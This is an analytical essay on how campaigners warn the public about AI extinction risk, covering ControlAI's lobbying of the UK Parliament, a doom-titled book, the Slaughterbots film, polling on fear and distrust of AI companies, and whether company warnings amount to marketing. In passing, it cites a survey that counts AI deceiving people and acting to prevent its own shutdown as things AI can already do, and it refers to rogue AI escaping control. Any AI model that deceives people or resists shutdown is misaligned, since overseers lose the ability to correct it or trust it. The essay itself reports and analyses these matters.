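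Pull the Plug has also published one of the harshest attacks on extinction warnings, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026). Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. Jones uses the word more narrowly, for companies that criticise themselves to sound powerful. He complains that journalists repeat the companies' round-number probabilities without asking for evidence. But he also writes that "the existential threat is very real", and gives rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure as examples. He therefore objects more to apocalyptic predictions and the people who make them than to the idea of catastrophic risk. The group's co-founder Frieda Lurken is milder. She told Transformer that there are "good points on both sides", and her group had just marched beside people who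 regularly talk about extinction.

Campaigners also recruit video creators to reach their followers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to warn their followers about rogue AI. A familiar presenter may earn more trust than a campaigner, though followers who later discover the campaign's involvement may feel used.

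### ControlAI's briefings in the UK Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, talks to lawmakers one at a time and gives the public a tool for writing to their representatives. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 and only staff attended the other 14, so the title slightly overstates the number of lawmakers.

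At each briefing, ControlAI asked for support for a four-sentence statement. When it first showed the text to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, which is good evidence that political advisers overestimated the danger of using the word. However, the statement says only that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority. An MP can sign that without believing that AI might kill anyone. Signers themselves commit to the claims that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and that the most powerful AI needs binding regulation.

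lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the cause before a meeting signed afterwards. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open-minded than those who refuse, so the same pitch would persuade fewer of the rest. lgonza and a co-author also compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it among the fastest in recent British politics. They belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they say so. Their comparison mixes MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Counting MPs alone gives a less flattering picture.

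| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs a year | Staff working on Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

The table leaves out peers, and ControlAI recruited about as many of them as MPs. It also had the hardest start, because MPs already knew about the other three campaigns' subjects, and the Big Ask needed only a signature on a parliamentary motion. ControlAI's result is impressive for a strange new subject, but it isn't a record. Growth in signatures also slowed. ControlAI passed 100 in December 2025, after roughly a year of systematic briefings, and added about 25 in the next five months. García Martínez instead describes growth that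 speeds up as supporters bring in colleagues, which may be true of debates and speeches.

The campaign has since gone further, seeking a UK ban on superintelligence. On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to impose one, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back it, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was the wrong approach. Bills of this kind very rarely become law. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported a similar bill in the United States.

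This is much firmer evidence of influence than there is for the Rayburn exhibition, since a lawmaker who supported the campaign introduced a text that the campaigners had written. The letter asked for a ban, a stronger demand than regulation, and still attracted at least three-quarters as many signatures as the earlier statement, which 93 MPs and peers had signed. A summer of alarming news about AI may have helped, and some of the signatories may not have signed the earlier statement.

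### A book with a blunt title

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, which Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes as "a global suicide bomb". Their immediate aim was to get people to discuss the danger openly. Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that if public figures started talking about it, it would stop feeling like something to discuss "in hushed tones".

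They ran the book's promotion like a political campaign. Soares asked supporters to order early, and *IABIED advertisement design competition* invited the public to design advertisements. The book reached seventh on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Advance orders count towards the first week's sales, so such a ranking partly measures how well authors have organised people who already agree with them.

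In *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a supporter admitted having assumed that few of the people who privately took extinction seriously would say so in public, especially on the cover of a book with that title. More scientists and academics did so than the supporter had expected. ControlAI similarly found that more MPs were willing to speak publicly than insiders had expected.

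Reviewers disagreed about the book. An online encyclopaedia article, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, records that Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, while the *Guardian*'s David Shariatmadari found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader who had been excited about the book because of the 2023 extinction statement was disappointed not to find a clear account of how modern AI works and why experts worry. A calmer title would not have fixed that lack of explanation, and the people who moved towards the book's view at the Harvard event had an hour of explanation as well as the title.

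### Slaughterbots

Eight years earlier, in 2017, the Future of Life Institute had tried a different kind of vividness with *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made with Stuart Russell. A salesman on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive. The drone flies at a dummy and blows a hole in the dummy's head. In the fictional news reports that follow, unknown attackers use swarms of such drones to kill politicians and then students who had shared a political video. According to *Killer Robots Are Here*, the film dramatised how easily someone could use autonomous weapons against opponents, journalists and dissidents. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation", because it combines technologies that already exist.

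Campaigners for a ban showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, alongside UN talks on autonomous weapons. A month later, Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, attacked it in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In an extract published by his think tank, CNAS (2017), he wrote that the film's "slick production quality helps to gloss over its leaps of logic". He accepted that the drones were feasible but disputed four other assumptions in the story, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes. These were that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that they would have no effective defence against them, that they would fail to keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large, coordinated attacks.

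Russell replied jointly with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", meaning that one person could launch a million as easily as ten. They argued that the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's doubts about a ban, and that an arms race would shift power from states to groups not bound by any treaty. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces these conclusions.

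Scharre's final point, in CNAS (2018), was that both sides agreed on what was technically possible and disagreed about how people and institutions would react. He meant this as conciliatory, but it is the best criticism of the film. Russell's closing speech lends his authority as a computer scientist to the film's engineering claims. The massacre depends on claims about politics, policing and defence, on which he has no special authority, and a viewer who has just watched it is in no position to separate the two kinds of claim. Like other absorbing stories, the film probably made its weaker claims about society's response more convincing along with its strong technical one.

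Later events have made the film look slightly more plausible than Scharre thought it was. Even in 2018, Scharre noted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that several armed groups had just launched mass drone attacks. Russia and Ukraine have since built millions of small attack drones, which makes his first doubt look misplaced. Most of these drones have had human pilots, though, and both armies have found defences that partly work, such as jamming and nets. Nothing like the film's massacres seems to have happened.

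The film gave people the word "slaughterbots". Andrew Yang used it when he called for a global ban on autonomous weapons during his campaign for US president, and some readers of Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry* answered that policy should not rest on propaganda. It is unknown whether the film changed policy. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. But they had been discussing the subject for 13 years, since before the film was made, so the agreement does not show that the film had any effect.

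### The case for saying all of it

People who favour plain warnings make a moral argument and a practical one. The moral argument is that a campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about job losses misleads listeners, who will reasonably conclude that job losses are the worst thing the campaigner expects. This argument doesn't depend on experimental evidence. ControlAI says it informs lawmakers "without mincing words" (ControlAI, 2026).

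The practical argument against softening is that it fails even as a tactic. García Martínez advises campaigners to keep the same message for different parties because lawmakers compare notes: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat". The experiment with the lawyer and the polluted river supports this, since pandering made the lawyer less persuasive, but its readers knew who his audience was. Someone who sees a single advertisement about AI and children can't know that the same group talked to a trade union about jobs.

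Another argument, made for the 2023 extinction statement, is that speaking out frees people who worry in private to do the same. The signatures and endorsements fit this argument well, but they leave out colleagues who decided the subject was for cranks, because such people rarely write to report this.

However, people who speak plainly about AI risk won't all give equally strong warnings. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that he once asked MIRI why a donor should fund it over newer, more polished groups, and it answered "moral clarity". He adds that most people in AI safety, himself included, are "uncertain and confused". Yudkowsky can say "everyone dies" sincerely because he expects it. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% would be exaggerating if they said the same thing, and would plainly say "probably not, but the chance is far too high". If everyone followed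 the advice to state their full fear, most of their warnings would therefore be milder than the book's title.

### The case for claiming less

The opposing camp has more data. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked extinction last, write that people "simply don't react well" to hearing about it. They point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the 2023 statement and the UK summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Search terms are a crude measure, since a frightened person might search for something else, but the contrast is still hard to dismiss.

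A randomised trial supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. This is better evidence than the message ranking because people were randomly assigned what to read. Willingness to act is also the outcome campaigners most want.

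But a warning can rank last without driving people away, and on average neither Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines nor fear appeals in general backfired. The claim that extreme warnings lose moderate listeners needs evidence that some listeners end up less concerned or less trusting than if they had heard nothing, and neither the trial nor the ranking provides that evidence.

The evidence also does not show that mild topics always beat severe ones. Transformer reported that other Social Change Lab research had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public. They say viewers could picture nuclear war because they knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If a warning's success depends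 on whether people can imagine the harm, as this explanation suggests, a campaigner who can help them picture losing control of AI might do as well with that topic as with jobs.

Campaigners on this side can be careless with their own examples too. Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom facial recognition misidentified, with forcing cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. A concrete victim probably does help a campaign, but San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

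The title of the post that reported the trial suggests a compromise, since its objection is only to mentioning extinction in the *first* sentence. Engagious took this approach in the second script for its focus groups, which starts with harms people already recognise, builds up to catastrophe, and then lists things the government could do, such as requiring a "kill switch" for emergencies. García Martínez, who does start with extinction, learned the value of proposing actions when a parliamentarian interrupted to ask "what can I do about it?" This order should satisfy the moral argument for plain speaking, because it hides nothing as long as the speaker reaches the frightening part.

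### Probabilities and dates

A number looks like the plainest warning of all. "A 10% chance of extinction" tells a listener far more than "AI could kill us all", which is compatible with anything from one in a billion upwards. The trouble starts when people repeat it. According to Jones, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a sixty-word news summary, mentions experts who see "over a 10% chance", and leaves out the period. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a decade works out at

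1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

a year, while 10% over a century is only about 0.1% a year. A reader without the period can't tell which of these the expert meant, and the first is ten times as urgent.

Campaigners have also misread numbers. In *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, PauseAI's supporters announced a protest by saying that the destruction of humanity was not just possible "but also likely", because average estimates ranged from 14% to 40%. Every figure in that range is below 50%, which makes it unlikely. Before the London march, PauseAI (2026) quoted Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies build superintelligence, which he compared to Russian roulette. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a chance of about 17%, so his range runs from less than one bullet to three. The 2023 survey of AI researchers doesn't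 obviously support his claim about "most experts", since the median answer to its broader question was 5%. But that question didn't assume that somebody builds superintelligence, as Russell's figure does. A researcher who thought there was a 50% chance of somebody building it, and that nothing else would cause the disaster, could answer 5% to the survey and still put the risk at 10% if superintelligence is built.

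It is also unclear how listeners respond to a number. In a 2023 US survey, 22% of people thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI. *Effective AI Outreach* calls this contrast striking, but the figures are compatible, because everyone in the 22% could have been among the 28% who worried at least a fair amount.

Jones dislikes these figures for being round, but a round figure is more honest than one like 11.3%, which nobody could justify. He makes a better point when he asks for the evidence behind them. But he overstates his own case when he says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. A month earlier, Anthropic had estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision.

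Giving a date in a warning is riskier than giving a probability, because the date can pass without the predicted event. Campaigners gave very different dates for when autonomous weapons could be built. Russell (2022) recalls that arms control groups insisted the weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years", while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Russell thought his colleagues were right, since all the components existed by 2015. Both forecasts were about what could be built, but the public tends to hear such forecasts as predictions of what will happen. Three years after *Slaughterbots*, a sceptic replying to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* was already citing the elapsed time as a reason not to treat such weapons as a means of mass destruction.

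The title of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, has the same problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at everything, but his median was 2028. Suppose a forecaster with the same most likely year and median gives a 10% chance of it happening by the end of 2026, 25% in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 47% later. Although 2027 is the most likely year, there is a 65% chance that it will end without AI reaching that level, which would make the forecaster look wrong.

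How foolish they ought to look depends on how sure they sounded. Suppose a listener is equally inclined to believe two experts, one of whom puts the chance of disaster within ten years at 10% and the other at 1%. After ten uneventful years, the listener's trust in the first should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

which is hardly a fall at all. If the first expert had said 90%, it should be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99), or about 9%. A modest probability is almost impossible to discredit, which protects the speaker but also means that the public can't use the outcome to catch a bad forecaster. In the two-message example earlier, the chance of being discredited decided how alarming a campaigner could afford to be, and a book title that names no date keeps that chance low.

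Real audiences may be harsher or more forgiving than this. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that a false alarm over one hurricane made little difference to whether people left before the next. Coastal residents know that hurricanes change course, and may forgive a forecaster who was open about that. AI campaigners can't count on their audiences being as familiar with the uncertainty in their warnings. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says that superintelligence "could arrive before 2030", and many readers will remember the year without the "could".

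### Whether radicals help moderates

Some people in AI safety worry that blunt groups will make cautious ones look ridiculous. Others hope that a group demanding a total ban will make one demanding audits look reasonable. Sociologists call both possibilities radical flank effects and have studied them mostly in other movements.

The hopeful version, in which radical groups help moderate ones, has decent support. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose as more radical ones became prominent in the 1960s. Many other things changed in that decade, so experiments are more convincing. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) described invented animal rights and climate movements to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one, because the moderates looked less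 extreme in comparison. Researchers, including Social Change Lab's staff, also surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London in 2022. Support for the much more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no control group, so other news that week could explain some of this.

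A radical group can help more moderate groups and still damage the cause. Omar Wasow (2020) studied American protests of the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones moved nearby voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Social Change Lab researcher Cathy Rogers nevertheless recommends "strategic and tactical diversity" to AI campaigners, with some groups trying to change how the public thinks and others pressing for particular measures.

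Much of this may not carry over to AI. In Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiments, radical tactics such as destroying property produced the benefit, but a radical agenda alone did not. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI have extreme demands but use conventional methods, such as marching with permission, writing books and meeting MPs. If the same result holds for AI, their bluntness should do little to make anyone else look moderate. The contrast also works only on people who have heard of both the radical and the moderate groups, and a march of 300 people on a quiet Saturday will not have made many people aware of them.

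## Surveys of what the public believes and whom it trusts

By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten human survival. Most also distrusted the people who run AI companies, even though some of those people had given the same warning. These attitudes are compatible, and some people may see AI as a threat partly because they distrust the people who run the companies.

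### How many people fear extinction

Several polls came out in the weeks after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of AI and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported the same poll, but people who consider the risk moderate are not necessarily terrified.

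Quinnipiac University, which pays for its own polls, published a higher figure on 30 September. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In late May and early June, the online magazine The Argument had surveyed 3,008 registered voters, and only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

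In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In a 2025 poll reported by Android Central, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

| Poll | Respondents | Answer counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
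| Reported by Android Central, 2025 | Americans | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

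Much of the variation comes from the questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned and Public First that the risk is moderate, but wouldn't tell The Argument that extinction is likely. A question about concern is also ambiguous, because some people will answer based on how probable the outcome is and others on how bad it would be.

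The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since people in both polls judged what was likely. People in the 2025 poll also rated how likely AI was to become too clever to control, which may have made them more pessimistic. But they also rated how likely it was to help cure cancer, and 60% thought that likely. Testing both wordings on the same day would help explain the gap.

YouGov ran two polls in 2023 on whether people were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The first, of 20,810 adults, asked about extinction after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought these earlier questions might have frightened people into saying they were concerned. In a second poll, YouGov dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question later, allowed people to say that extinction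 from AI was impossible, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. In both polls, 46% said they were concerned, so the earlier questions seem to have made little difference. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%).

Naming a cause may matter more. Before the second poll mentioned any particular threat, 43% of people were concerned about the human race ending. More were later concerned about AI ending it, although that is only one way it could end. AI researchers made a similar mistake in the AI Impacts survey. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned, again lower than the 2023 figure for AI.

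Sampling error is too small to explain such differences. A CBS News (2026) poll in May had 2,064 respondents, the same number as Public First's, but its margin of error is 2.7 points rather than 2.2. The CBS margin is larger because it allows for weighting, which adjusts the sample to resemble the population and usually makes the estimate less precise. Neither margin covers possible differences between people who join online survey panels and everyone else, which could bias the results in either direction, depending on the question. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did, so a panel of keen internet users might overstate concern. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, non-users were more pessimistic, and 54% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on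 the country, compared with 29% of heavy users.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked adults about the speed of AI development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The parties agreed more about what the government should do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

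Support for halting AI development depends on which alternatives a survey offers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, paid for it. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. People rated each approach separately, so many must have supported both. Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose to pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

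A campaigner for a ban could quote the first figure and an AI company could quote the last, and both would be accurate. The four-option question is the most useful because it separates people who want a halt from people who would accept one if the only alternative were continuing as before. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. They were optimistic about what AI could do for science, but most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

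YouGov's second 2023 poll also tested whether citing a warning changes support for a pause. It randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. With no arguments, 57% supported a six-month pause. When the question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one and quoted their fears, 61% supported it. When the question also included the critics' reply, 60% did. With about 333 people per version, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the leaders' warning may have had no effect. Respondents might also have already heard about the leaders' letter, which had been in the news for two weeks.

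### Accepting the danger but not the priority

In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain's title says that they "don't care", which is harsh, because a voter with only two choices can care about a third issue. Since 27% thought extinction was likely in total, only about 2% both thought so and named AI, compared with 6% who named AI overall. Rounding makes this uncertain, but it seems that most voters who named AI did not think extinction was likely.

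In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group whose donors include funders worried about AI, asked people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction to explain why in their own words. In the group's earlier polling, 59% of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. The most common theme, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought that AI was not a threat yet but might become one.

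The most common objection was therefore to the word "priority", not to the danger or to the people who had signed. Evidence that extinction is possible would not answer this objection, but evidence that it could happen soon might. The 23% need an argument about the danger itself. A campaign that assumes both groups haven't heard how frightening AI is will probably waste its time on those who objected to "priority".

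When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 73% who said they were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists using chatbots, and a campaigner who cites that figure to support the argument about losing control of AI is claiming too much.

### Whom people trust

In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had "not so much", and 3% trusted them a lot. CNBC and Generation Lab, a firm that specialises in polling young people, asked about nine leaders by name in 2026, and a majority of respondents distrusted each one. Anthropic paid for a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions about AI.

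This distrust dates back to at least August 2023, when 82% of voters in a YouGov poll didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. YouGov conducted the poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and it appears in a list compiled by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules for AI. Such groups have an interest in showing that the public distrusts AI companies, while Anthropic would presumably have preferred the opposite. Since sponsors with different interests got similar answers, the general finding is probably right.

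The Future of Life Institute asked people in a survey whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers were among the most trusted at every level of knowledge about AI. Other trusted sources included international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One person in five trusted nobody. That share was 26% among people who knew the most about AI, by the survey's own test, so a better-informed audience may be less willing to trust any speaker.

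However, the test of knowledge, which asked what AI can already do, was flawed. Its correct answers included that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who already accept the warnings about AI would tend to get these right. In the survey, 79% of high scorers but only 48% of low scorers saw possible extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and part of that gap may come from how the survey defined knowledge. Low scorers also trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

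In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly on prudence, and worried that their work was having unintended consequences. Such doubts weaken a warning about AI less than doubts about competence would, because a scientist whom people consider careless can still credibly describe how dangerous the work is.

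### Distrusting a company and believing its warning

When people say they don't trust AI companies, they usually mean they don't expect the companies to behave well. Whether a company means what it says and whether it is right are separate judgements. For example, someone could think that the head of an AI company is greedy but sincerely afraid of the technology, and that the fear is justified.

The Quinnipiac results show that many people combine distrust with fear. Of all respondents, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible,

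73 + 74 − 100 = 47

percent of Americans must belong to both. Nearly half the country, at the very least, accepts that AI might threaten humanity and distrusts the people in charge of it.

In a Public First poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. If these results and Quinnipiac's describe the same public, at least roughly a quarter of Americans think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them.

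The leaders may have looked more sincere because days earlier they had called for a slowdown, which seems to be against their interests. The two answers also leave out some possibilities, such as a leader who believes the warning and is glad of the publicity, or one who exaggerates to get rules that hurt competitors. The 26% who chose marketing did not necessarily think AI was safe.

Distrust can even make some warnings more believable. A claim that AI might escape its makers' control is easier to accept if the makers seem careless. In the CBS News poll of May 2026, 78% of Americans said that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. Respondents could give more than one motive, and 71% mentioned scientific and medical advances. Among liberals, 86% saw a desire for power, compared with 75% of conservatives. In the Engagious focus groups, liberals were also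 more easily convinced than conservatives by company heads' warnings.

Focus groups are small, and liberals differ from conservatives in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. In the same research, participants heard an optimistic script about AI and didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. A company that people distrust may find it easier to convince them of bad news about its products than of good news.

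It is hard to tell from a poll whether distrust has made a warning more or less persuasive. Suppose one listener trusts an AI company to be careful and puts the chance of disaster at 5%, while another thinks the company is reckless and puts it at 20%. The company then issues a warning. The first listener thinks the company is three times as likely to do this if the danger is real as if it isn't. The second suspects a sales pitch and thinks it only 1.5 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the first listener's estimate rises from 5% to 14% and the second's from 20% to 27%. The distrustful listener is still more worried, but the warning raised their estimate by less. A pollster who questioned people like these after the warning would find that the distrustful ones were more worried, and might wrongly conclude that distrust had made the warning more persuasive.

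### Why no single campaign can take the credit

Concern about extinction has risen since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A broader question later that month showed a similar political divide. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

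It is tempting to treat conservatives as a control group and credit the warnings with the difference:

(61 − 42) − (44 − 45) = 20

percentage points. But conservatives heard the warnings too. The gap shows that something affected liberals differently, and the most obvious candidate is party politics. President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed talk of extinction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed.

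The warnings may still have had an effect that doesn't show in the totals. Republicans became more confident in AI over those two years, but conservatives did not become less afraid of it, perhaps because the warnings offset the president's reassurance. The polls are about equally consistent with the warnings having had no effect.

The choice of starting date matters too. In research for Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. A campaign that began in 2025 could cite this rise as a success, but one that began in 2023, when the figure was 40%, could not. YouGov's baseline dates from just after the pause letter of March 2023, so it may already include any effect the letter had on public opinion.

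People have also come to worry about AI without any help from campaigners, for example over jobs. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 71% of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that young adults' concern has kept rising, and also point to worry about job losses. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives hardly changed, even in a year of alarming news. It was 55% in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and 53% by late September.

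The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, which is a better method than comparing separate samples. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Opinion moved on something people might see being built near their homes, as the research on climate images would suggest.

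A campaign could measure its own effect by choosing towns at random, advertising in half of them and polling in all of them. National polls are too imprecise for this. The change in answers to Annenberg's question about the country had a margin of error of almost 5 points, so the poll would not have detected a campaign that changed the minds of 2% of adults, or about five million Americans.

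## Whether AI companies' warnings are marketing

About a quarter of Americans think AI leaders who warn of extinction are marketing their products. This charge could mean that the warnings help sell AI, that the leaders give them in order to sell it, or that the danger isn't real. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the earlier Bayesian example showed that the third doesn't follow from the first two.

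Critics say AI companies' warnings could benefit them by advertising their products' power, distracting politicians from harm that AI is already doing, or bringing in rules that protect large firms from small ones. These accusations became more pressing in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown about two months before the company sold shares to the public.

### Danger as an advertisement

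Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", aimed the term mainly at academics and journalists who repeated inflated claims while criticising them. Other writers have since applied the idea to the companies. Serazio (2026) makes the argument most fully in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio argues that because AI costs vast sums and its business model is still speculative, investors need to believe that it is the most powerful technology in history. On this view, nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone, so warnings of extinction help companies raise money, whether or not the speaker intends this.

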